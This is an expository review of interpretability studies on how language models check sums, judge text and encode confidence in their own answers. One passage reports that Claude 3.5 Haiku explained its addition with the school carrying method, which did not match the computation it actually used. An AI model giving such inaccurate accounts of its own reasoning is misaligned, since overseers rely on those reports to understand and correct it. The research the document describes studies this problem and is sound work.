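One of these heads, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from a digit of the answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two match. In "5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples", the first digits match and the second digits don't, so attention is high for the first pair and low for the second. In "5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples", both pairs match, and the head produces the same pattern as for a correct solution. Other heads attend to digits that differ.

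A check of this kind doesn't require the value of 5 + 8. If the models rely on such a check, they should miss an error that the solution repeats, and the last column of the table shows that they do. Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell to about 12%, well below the score for random verdicts, because it called most of the flawed solutions valid. The mathematics model, which had been almost perfect at spotting a mismatch, became the worst of the four. Yet every model gave the correct sum every time when the researchers cut the prompt off after "5 + 8 =".

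To test whether the consistency heads control the verdict, the researchers gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of six of these heads with patterns from solutions whose error appeared only in the sum. The model then detected far more of the repeated errors. The other three models also improved when the researchers patched between two and six heads. As a control, the researchers patched equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

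The researchers multiplied the patched attention weights by between 3.1 and 3.4. A token's attention weights normally add up to one, so the patch was stronger than anything the heads do in normal operation. It also produced the right verdict for the wrong reason, because it supplied the pattern for a mismatch when the two numbers were the same. The patch is evidence that these heads can determine the verdict, but it gives the model no information about what 5 + 8 is.

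### A sum that forms too late

To find the circuit that computes sums, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared prompts that stopped at the equals sign, such as "5 + 8 =" and "3 + 9 =". Most of the edges they found in this circuit were in the higher layers. They also trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the residual stream while the model processed a solution with a repeated error. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers.

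Other researchers also found that results form late. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) examines Llama-3.2-3B, one of the same four models, on arithmetic with an intermediate step. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer. The intermediate result became the top-scoring token in 64% of prompts, always between layers 16 and 27. In a deeper model, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports signs that the network had identified a subtraction task by about layer 9, but its predictions approached the right number only after layer 34.

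The order matters because, in a transformer, a head in layer 12 can read an earlier token only in the form it had after layer 11. If the sum forms in layer 22, no middle-layer head can use it, even at later tokens. Heads above layer 22 could, but few layers remain, and the scores on repeated errors suggest that these models make little use of the sum there.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to repair this by moving the information themselves. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the residual stream at layer 22 from the first digit of the written result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the "1" of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, and its own prediction would be 3. The repair makes that prediction available in an early layer at the next token, where the prompt has a 6 instead. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum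 alone did not fall much. The repair also worked well in the mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini, but Llama-3.2-3B gained less. The researchers report no comparison with an unrelated vector added at the same place, so part of the gain could come from the disturbance itself.

Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and the probe could read the sum most clearly from its middle layers, which fits the explanation. The mathematics model fits less well, because it caught the fewest repeated errors even though the probe was moderately accurate on its middle layers.

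A model that writes out its reasoning can make a similar repair without outside help. Once it has written "13" as part of its check, the number enters the network again at the first layer, where every later component can use it. The experiment required an immediate one-word verdict, so the results may not apply to a model that reworks the problem first. Size alone does not explain the weakness, since Chen and colleagues found that training on self-verification greatly improved the verdicts of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on its own solutions.

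### Would the repair work on a model's own errors?

The repair depends on the written digit differing from the model's prediction, which a planted error guarantees. If the model had written "16" itself under greedy decoding, its prediction after the "1" would have been 6, and the copied vector might confirm the mistake.

The model's internal state might also contain more than its prediction. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems, chosen so that it got about half of them right. They trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result. In the last layers, one probe could decode the first digit the model was about to write and another could decode the first digit of the correct sum, both with more than 90% accuracy. The second probe worked even when the model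 went on to write something else. Detectors built from such probes identified errors with over 90% accuracy.

A probe trained on sums might learn to add the two numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 that could read the numbers in the question almost perfectly. A probe that did its own addition should have been able to produce the correct sum from that layer too, but probes could do so only much later in the network. The researchers think the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct sum, which the probe refines and the model sometimes fails to use.

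On word problems that needed only addition, they used the detectors to choose which steps the model should redo. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. Some of the information needed to catch an error is therefore present in the model when it makes the error, although in this experiment a separate classifier had to extract it.

### Does this establish two circuits?

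Bertolazzi and colleagues describe computing and checking as structurally dissociated, mainly because the checking circuits lie in the middle layers and the computing circuits in the higher ones. They report how much the two checking circuits overlap with each other, but not how much either overlaps with a computing circuit. They also didn't disable one kind of circuit to see whether the model could still do the other task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) makes a fuller comparison, testing how well the circuit for one task performs another.

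Patching can also miss relevant components here, because it traces only what differs between the two prompts. The flawed and correct solutions are identical up to the wrong digit, so the network's computation before that digit is identical too, including any sum it computes at the equals sign. The checking circuit therefore could not have included the components that add 5 and 8 at the equals sign, even if the verdict depended on them.

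Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that a circuit with high average faithfulness may still fail on individual inputs, and that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

The repeated errors are better evidence than the circuit diagrams. A model that compared the written result with its own sum would reject "5 + 8 = 16" whatever number of apples came next, but these models mostly accepted it when that number was also 16. This suggests they made little use of their own sum when judging the result, even though they could compute it correctly. Phi-3-Mini's 41% is consistent with some use of it.

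This supports a narrow version of the "different circuits" claim. When a small model has to give an immediate verdict on a simple addition that someone else supplied, the verdict depends largely on attention heads that match numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues first described the dissociation as a reason why "current LLMs" struggle to detect simple errors, but narrowed this to "smaller-sized LLMs" in the published abstract. Arithmetic may also be unusual, because studies of models used as judges, covered in the next section, report an evaluation stage that several judging tasks share.

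### A model that checks its own attempts

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model as it judged text it had just produced, whereas no model had written the solutions in the earlier prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a number puzzle called CountDown by rewarding correct final answers, following the recipe DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning models. In the puzzle, the model has to combine a few given numbers, such as 20, 14 and 40, to reach a target, such as 28.

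After training, the model always used the same format. It wrote one attempt after another, marked each failed attempt "(not 28)" and finished with "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)". The verdict was therefore a single token after the opening bracket, "this" or "not", which made it easy to study.

Lee and colleagues first trained probes to tell the two verdicts apart, and the probes were over 90% accurate in most layers. They then looked for weights that push the residual stream in the directions the probes had found. The MLPs in this model are gated linear units, and each outputs a sum of fixed vectors scaled by amounts that depend on the input. Some of the vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction raise the scores of words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correct". Vectors near the opposite direction raise the scores of words for failure, many of them Chinese. When the researchers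 set the success vectors in the second half of the network to zero, the model gave "this" a lower probability but usually still output it.

The attention heads mattered more. Since the target is in the prompt, a head can compare it with the result of an attempt. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target when an attempt was right. Lee and colleagues reran 300 puzzles the model had originally solved, turning these heads off whenever it was about to give a verdict, and it almost always failed to recognise its correct solutions. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success vectors. Turning off the top three, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. The activity of most of the success vectors dropped sharply, many to around zero, and the model wrote "not" after correct solutions and went on searching.

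The model had solved every test puzzle, so the experiment shows that it needs the three heads to accept a right answer. The experiment reveals much less about how the model rejects a wrong one, because the model writes "not" when the heads are off. The heads were off only when the model gave its verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether they also help with the arithmetic. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different small sets, and turning those off also disabled checking. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only to have found critical components of a circuit that may be larger.

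The check resembles the one in Bertolazzi's models, as both compare numbers already in the text. If the model made an arithmetic error and an attempt wrongly came out at 28, these heads would presumably still find a match. Lee and colleagues call this kind of check context-based verification. They expect checks that draw on general knowledge to work through similar internal states, but they did not test any such checks.

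Before the puzzle training, the model had similar parts. Given five worked examples, it could solve puzzles in the same format, and turning off the heads that attended to the target disrupted its checking, as it did in the trained model. The three heads from layer 17 had less effect than they did after training. Training may have strengthened and concentrated a mechanism that was already there.

Checking was harder to disrupt in a larger, general-purpose reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Lee and colleagues had to turn off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads to disrupt it, and even then the effect was mostly temporary. The model would mark a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait", recheck the sum and accept it. It apparently had other ways to judge the solution, including rereading what it had written.

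### Claude's account of its own addition

Self-critique also includes explanations, and a model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not describe the computation that produced it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel routes, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

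Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own method of doing arithmetic during training. The description need not match the method. The same could be true of a critique, so a model's statement that it rechecked the carry is weak evidence that any component did so.

The example involves a model explaining a correct answer, so it doesn't show that models judge answers with separate components. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The model could have a carrying step that the researchers did not capture, although the routes they found are enough to produce the sum.

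### Larger models and natural errors

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between computing and checking circuits in a much larger model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest follow-up. It tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer. The researchers planted an arithmetic error, such as "3 + 4 = 6", in that reasoning and let the model continue.

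The three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rarely corrected the error in their written reasoning. On school-level word problems, the reasoning usually carried the error through to a wrong conclusion. Yet in 55 to 78% of cases, the model then gave the right final answer. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model answered $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its written reasoning more often, especially on harder problems.

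One explanation for the silent recoveries is that the models ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the original question and by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The recoveries continued in both tests, and also on newly written problems that could not have been in the training data.

The researchers then subtracted the average activations of ordinary runs from those of runs with a silent recovery to get what they call a critique vector. Adding it to the residual stream raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on word problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also improved detection of mistakes in written solutions by about 5 points on a separate test. The vector can therefore influence checking, but the study does not compare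 the components that produce it with those that do the arithmetic.

Models recovered much less often from their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of ordinary problems. That figure understates the models' ability to recover, because their reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, they recovered in 0 to about 11% of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems, which is still far below the rate for planted errors. Part of the difference must arise because the planted errors were mostly in problems the models could otherwise solve, while their own errors were concentrated in problems they found hard.

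In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted errors into written reasoning, added a correction after each one and trained models on the result. The models learned to correct errors like the planted ones but not the errors they made themselves. This happened even on toy tasks, and even though the planted errors covered the overall range of real ones.

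Larger models do hold information about their own errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's written reasoning was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only surface features of the text. The models' stated confidence differed little between wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) and correct reasoning (4.87). The pattern held across three model families with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, a probe like this may partly detect how hard a problem is, which would help it predict errors without recognizing any actual mistake. The section on outside observers discusses this question.

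Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors. They tried steering, using the probe to choose among several attempts, asking the model to correct itself, and activation patching, which made the output incoherent. The repair in Qwen-2.5-1.5B was easier because the copied activation contained the right result of a sum the model could already do, and the model only had to reject the wrong one. A signal that something is wrong does not contain the right answer, but it could still improve a verdict if the model used it when judging. A later section describes experiments that test this directly on a confidence signal that models store just after an answer.

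## Tracing the circuits of models used as judges

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) open *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency* with a model that rates two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. The model may have judged the pair differently the second time, or it may have reached the same judgment but failed to express it accurately in a word. To find out which, the researchers traced circuits in language models acting as judges, which developers use when there is too much text for people to grade.

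The two answers need not conflict. A model that calls sentences similar only when it rates them 4 or higher would give both answers from a single judgment. Some of the disagreement between formats therefore arises because the scales offer different sets of answers.

### How ratings depend on the scale

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, had five models, all now old, grade the same texts on several scales. The models' yes/no verdicts agreed poorly with their scores out of 10 on every criterion, including factuality and conciseness.

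Newer judges also depend heavily on the scoring format. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 chatbot responses in five formats. With an accept/reject verdict, two or more responses tied for best in 77 to 78% of prompts. A scale of 0 to 100 produced fewer ties, but it was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, because the judges mostly gave multiples of five. The number of ties depended almost entirely on the format rather than the model. Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Qwen2.5 70B gave even the worse response in each pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, so a small change in score could reverse a ranking.

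Coarse scales and random variation explain part of the inconsistency without any fault in the circuits. Feldhus and colleagues looked for another part, which arises when the model converts an internal judgment into a particular kind of answer.

### A stage that ratings and labels share

The study tested five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, on five tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), how similar two sentences were, how positive a customer review was and how helpful a chatbot's response was. For each task, the models gave a rating from 1 to 5 under one prompt and a label, such as "Yes" or "No", under another.

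The researchers paired items of equal length with opposite correct judgments, such as a five-star and a one-star review, and put both into the same prompt. They left out middling cases, so the circuits come from clear-cut judgments and may not explain a 3 out of 5. As the output to trace, they used the expected rating, which averages the five ratings by their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

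They then scored edges with a version of edge attribution patching that treats each token position separately. The ordinary method adds up an edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identified two problems with this. An edge that raises the output at one token and lowers it at another can have a total near zero, and an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a single large effect. In the small model GPT-2, cancellation alone changed 17% of the top-ranked edges, while using different data changed about 4%.

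For an edge within a single token, the score is the usual edge attribution patching estimate multiplied by *m*, which is 1 or −1, depending on which prompt has the higher rating. When an attention head moves information from token *i* to token *j*, the score is

$$m \cdot A_{j,i} \cdot \left(V_i^{\text{clean}} - V_i^{\text{corr}}\right) \cdot \nabla Z_j$$

where *A* is the attention weight, *V* is what the head reads at token *i*, *Z* is its output at token *j* and ∇*Z* is the sensitivity of the expected rating to that output.

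To test a circuit, Feldhus and colleagues ran the corrupted prompt and restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. For comparison, Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task. In the same model, restoring 200 edges recovered almost nothing on reviews and chatbot responses.

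These counts make judging look simpler than it is. In Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough to judge chatbot responses, but the rest of the network was still running, with the instruction and the rating scale in place. An edge late in the network carries the results of earlier layers, so forming the judgment must involve much more than those five edges.

The researchers traced the label prompts in the same way. They call the components that appeared in both circuits for a task the Latent Evaluator. It lies in the middle and late layers and consists largely of MLPs that process the text being judged. The components found in only one of the two circuits are the Task Formatters, which output a number or a label. For ratings, these are mostly attention heads in the last layers, at the token where the model outputs the rating.

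An intersection contains every part that both formats need, including any that only carry a result to the end of the prompt. Three of the shared heads in Gemma-3-12B, all in its last three layers, do roughly that.

Circuits for different tasks also overlapped. In Gemma-3-12B, two tasks shared 16 to 42% of their combined edges, compared with less than 7% for random sets. Two halves of the data for a single task agreed on only 22 to 77% of edges in that model, so some of the difference between tasks is sampling noise. The choice of algorithm mattered more. A slower method that tests edges one at a time, run on ten pairs, agreed with the main method on only 2 to 3% of edges, though it agreed on a larger share of components. The evidence for a shared region is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular set of edges.

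### Removing the shared stage

If the shared stage is specific to judging, removing it should leave a model's knowledge intact. Feldhus and colleagues took the components that the grammar, entailment and similarity tasks had in common, set them to zero and tested what knowledge remained. In one test, the models had to complete statements of fact such as "The capital of France is", with no options to choose from. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs in each of three runs.

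| Model | Parts removed | Facts recalled, intact model | Shared stage removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 44.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 62.7% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 62.3% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 60.3% | 49.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 59.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

Removing the shared stage eliminated nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's recall (first row), but removing ten random parts did just as much damage, because losing any nine of its MLPs stops a model of this size from working. Without that control, the first result would suggest that judging and recall use the same parts. In the Gemma models, the shared stage did matter for recall, since removing it lowered recall by 13 to 16 points more than removing random parts did.

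On the other knowledge tests, which included multiple-choice exams and true/false claims, removing the shared stage from the Qwen and Llama models nearly always did less damage than removing random sets of parts. This is the main evidence that the stage is specialised. The random sets matched the stage in the number and type of parts, but apparently not in depth. They can include early MLPs, which every later layer depends on, so removing them may do more damage for reasons unrelated to judging. In Qwen2.5-14B, the result of removing two random MLPs varied so much (a standard deviation of 17 points) that the comparison in the table means little.

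Gemma-3-12B is the clear exception. Without the shared stage, its score on clinical exam questions fell from 79% to 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Removing only the three shared heads lowered it to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Removing the shared heads did not affect the recall of facts. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions involve judging, because the model must decide which option is right. However, deciding whether a claim is true also involves judging, and accuracy on that test fell by only 2.5 points. The heads may instead help the model select an option's letter.

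Judging collapsed when the researchers removed the stage's edges one after another, replacing each edge's value with the one from the opposite prompt. This replacement supplies a contrary judgment, whereas setting a component to zero supplies nothing. The damage to judging therefore can't be compared directly with the damage to knowledge.

Feldhus and colleagues also traced a circuit for answering yes/no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in which the shared judging stage looked separate from knowledge, that circuit contained 76 to 90% of the stage's components, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They conclude that answering such questions uses the components for judging, though it would be equally fair to say that judging uses the components for answering.

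### Moving a judgment from one format to another

The researchers tested whether the shared stage holds the judgment. They recorded its activations while a model rated an item 5 out of 5, then inserted those activations while the same model was labelling an item it would normally reject. If the shared stage holds the judgment and the output stage only translates it, the label should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on the entailment task. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

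| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer worked almost perfectly, and the model never produced a "5" where a label belonged. The inserted activations evidently conveyed approval without the numeric format. But in 16 of the 24 combinations, fewer than half of the labels changed.

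Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output stages. They found that in Gemma-3-27B the output stage spreads its support across all three labels of the entailment task, so a general signal of approval doesn't correspond to any single label. Qwen2.5-7B changed its label 99% of the time on the same task, so having three labels can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that the activations might be specific to the format in the models where the transfer failed.

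Steering gave mixed support. A direction computed from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's expected rating for entailment from 2.75 to 4.94, and all five models responded in the same way to some directions from other tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered the ratings. The models therefore seem to represent approval in a similar way across subjects. But a direction computed from yes/no similarity prompts did not reliably raise similarity ratings, as it should have if the yes/no and rating formats used exactly the same signal. It lowered the ratings in two models, left them almost unchanged in two and raised them slightly in Llama.

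Inserting a favourable label's activations into a rating prompt also had little effect. The expected rating usually rose, but the model's chosen rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs in all but two combinations. There is good evidence that ratings and labels share a judgment in Qwen2.5-7B and in a few combinations elsewhere. For the other models, a judgment partly specific to the format fits the results about as well as a shared one.

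### What the output loses

A model that outputs a single rating discards information about how close the alternatives were. Feldhus and colleagues tested several ways of reading a model's judgment against human labels for similarity, reviews and chatbot responses. In 14 of 15 combinations, the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their output probabilities, correlated better with the labels than the model's chosen rating did, though never by more than about 0.06. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the circuit. Reading a single direction inside the shared stage sometimes helped more, raising the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B on similarity. On chatbot responses, no method achieved a correlation above 0.54 in any model, so a better output stage would probably not make these models good judges of such responses.

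Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a larger loss when they had 50 open models choose between two answers, the worse of which looked better. The models chose correctly 46% of the time, while probes trained on their activations reached 85%. Much of the probes' accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 69%, compared with 51% when trained on shuffled labels. The models held information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect, although the probes were trained on human labels.

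The advantage disappeared when the models scored one answer at a time against a list of criteria, a task closer to those in the circuit study and to most self-evaluation. When models compared two answers, patching could reliably change the decision starting about 58% of the way through the network, but when they scored one, it could do so only in the last tenth. A finished judgment is therefore less likely to be already present in the middle layers when a model rates a single answer.

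### From other people's sentences to the model's own

The circuit study provides evidence that some models have a partly separable stage for judging, and it shows that converting a judgment into a token can cause some of the inconsistency between formats. It does not establish whether writing and judging use different circuits, because Feldhus and colleagues compared judging with recalling facts and answering questions, not with writing the text being judged. That text came from existing datasets, so no model was judging its own work.

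Results from models judging other people's text may not carry over to models judging their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat models predict the next token with less uncertainty when they process their own text than when they process another model's. The effect was absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. Lower uncertainty means that the activations entering any judging circuit differ, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a different circuit.

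*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) comes closer to tracing how a model uses its own answer. It compares conversations where the model earlier answered "Yes" with ones where it answered "No", and looks for the attention heads that carry the effect of that answer to the next one. Ten heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest chat models, but the top ten accounted for only 28 to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. A judging circuit found in a small model may likewise be much more spread out in a large one. However, the heads identified here carry the influence of an earlier answer and don't necessarily assess whether it was right.

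An experiment to close the gap would study how one model writes and judges its own answers. Researchers would sample several answers to each question and keep the questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. This would give them pairs of answers that differ in correctness but not in subject. They would trace one circuit for choosing between the right and wrong answers during writing, and another for judging the finished answer. They would trace the verdict in two formats to exclude components that only produce a number or a label. Some pairs should keep the same answer but change the question, because patching would otherwise miss components that solve the problem again during the check.

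The researchers would then disable the judging circuit while the model writes, and the writing circuit while it judges answers saved earlier. As a control, each test would be repeated with the same number of randomly chosen parts disabled, matched for type and depth. If disabling each circuit damaged mainly its own task, the circuits would be separate. If disabling the writing circuit also ruined the verdicts, but disabling the judging circuit left the answers intact, the model would probably be judging by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Repeating the tests with another model's answers to the same questions, matched for correctness, would show whether the judging circuit changes when the model judges its own text.

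## Intervening on the confidence signal stored after an answer

Most of the circuit studies above gave models text that someone else had written. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) intervened on a model while it rated its own answers. They wanted to find out when the model computes this rating and what information goes into it. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions briefly, without reasoning. Then, in a new prompt, they showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The model chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

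### When the rating forms, and from what

The model might evaluate its answer only at the end of the prompt, when it has to output a rating. Kumaran and colleagues call this the just-in-time hypothesis. Under the alternative, cached retrieval, the network evaluates every answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it if asked for a rating. In the prompt, a newline separates the answer from the instructions about confidence. Because of the causal mask, nothing the network computes at the newline can depend on those instructions. Any rating it holds there must therefore have formed before the request, which would support cached retrieval.

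The confidence signal may be first-order, meaning it uses only the token probabilities from which the answer was chosen, or second-order, meaning it also uses an evaluation of the finished answer.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.35. Under greedy decoding it outputs "Sydney". If it later consults the same probabilities, it will find that 0.4 is low, but no other answer scores higher, so it has no reason to switch. If it had given "Sydney" 0.9, the mistake would look exactly like a correct answer with the same probability. A second-order signal could put "Canberra" ahead once "Sydney" is on the page. (With longer answers, the argument holds only for each token in turn, because greedy decoding can miss the answer that is most probable as a whole.)

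A purely first-order system could detect some of its errors by rejecting every answer below some probability, since many of those answers would be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that such a system cannot detect its errors at all is therefore too strong. A better test is whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones that have the same probability.

### Interventions on single tokens

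Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. The researchers intervened at one token and one layer at a time, mainly at the newline after the answer and at the colon that ends the prompt, where the model outputs its rating. As a control, they did the same at the token just after the newline.

The steering vector was the average activation over 25 "Almost certain" trials minus the average over 25 "No chance" trials. All of these trials used questions that the model had answered correctly, so the vector cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the model's confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating.

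For the patching experiment, the researchers used 200 answers that the model had rated highly. They first erased each answer by replacing its tokens' input vectors with averages from other trials, and the model's confidence rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single token to see how much confidence returned. In the noising experiment, they left the answer in place and replaced the activation at one token with an average over confident and unconfident trials.

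In the fourth experiment, the researchers took the newline activation from a question where the model was unsure and inserted it into a question where it was confident, or the reverse. They matched the pairs for length and, as a control, swapped activations between trials of similar confidence, which disturbs the network without supplying a different rating. The recipient's rating moved towards the donor's, although its question and answer had not changed.

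| Experiment | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strong effect, peak at layers 21–25 | Strong effect, peak at layers 30–35 | None |
| Patching | 24% of confidence restored at layer 25 | Nearly all restored, after layer 30 | None |
| Noising | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | None |
| Swaps | Shift towards the donor, peak at layer 26 | Same shift, in later layers | None |

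The near-total recovery at the final colon means little, because the model computes its output directly from that vector. The order of the effects is more informative. In all four experiments, intervening at the newline has an effect several layers earlier than intervening at the colon, as expected if the network stores a rating at the newline and later moves it to the colon.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the interventions had put the network into unnatural states. They report that the altered activations stayed within the range of ordinary variation between trials, but their own figures put the stronger steering slightly outside it. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 to 0.994 at the newline, while 95% of natural pairs score at least 0.998. The control is a better defence against this concern, because disturbing the next token by the same amount had no effect on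 the rating.

### How much of the rating passes through the newline

Restoring the newline recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence. The researchers point out that full recovery was unlikely because the erased answer was still corrupting every other token and layer. Recovering a quarter is not enough to establish their claim that cached retrieval is the dominant route to the rating.

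To trace the route more directly, they set the attention from one token to another to zero, which stops information from passing between them, and counted how often the model's rating changed. When they stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control that blocked an irrelevant token. The model therefore does not seem to evaluate the answer by rereading it at the colon.

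Blocking the colon from attending to the newline also had no effect with the full prompt, but that prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the two, and information could have passed through any of them. The researchers therefore wrote a very short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings, mostly when the block covered layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. These results indicate that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the rating.

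Information from the answer also reaches the rating through other tokens that attend to the answer directly, not only through the newline. With the full prompt, preventing all later tokens from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings. Letting only the newline attend to it reduced this to 20%. Blocking attention to the whole answer changed 70% of ratings, or 40% when the newline was exempt. The newline's access therefore reduced the share of changed ratings by 30 percentage points in each case.

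Those other tokens are mostly the instructions about confidence. They come after the newline, so the model could be doing some of its evaluation there, in response to the request. Kumaran and colleagues say they have ruled out just-in-time computation, but they have done so only at the final colon.

The experiment also doesn't establish that confidence forms automatically as the model writes. The researchers measured activations at the newline while the model reread its answer in a new prompt, which began by introducing a question and an answer the model had given before. They argue that these activations are the same as in the original generation, since a transformer's state depends only on the preceding text. But the preceding text was different, because the prompt that produced the answers began with the confidence instructions. The experiments show that the network evaluates a finished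 answer before it receives a request to rate it, but not that it did so when it first wrote the answer.

### What the rating adds to token probabilities

To test whether the rating is more than a readout of log-probabilities, the researchers predicted it with linear regressions. One regression used six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, the minimum, the maximum, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Another added the activations at the newline. If *R²* is the share of the variance in ratings that a regression explains on trials it was not fitted to, the unique contribution of the activations is

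$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max\left(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}\right)$$

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance. The activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, whose final vector produces the first answer token. If the rating were a readout of the signal behind that choice, disturbing this token should change it. Steering, patching and noising there all had no effect. The activations also contained much less about the rating. A regression explained about 20% of the variance from this colon and about 75% from the newline. (That 75% is higher than the unique 38% above, probably because the two analyses constrained the regressions differently.)

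These results are strong evidence against a simple readout of the answer's probability, but weaker evidence that the model evaluates answers separately from producing them. The answer is already in the prompt when the model rates it, so the model can evaluate the words themselves and has little need for the internal state that produced the first token. The test also did not alter the positions that produced any later tokens.

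All six summaries use raw log-probabilities, without the correction for common wording that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed. Such a correction might recover some of the extra 38%.

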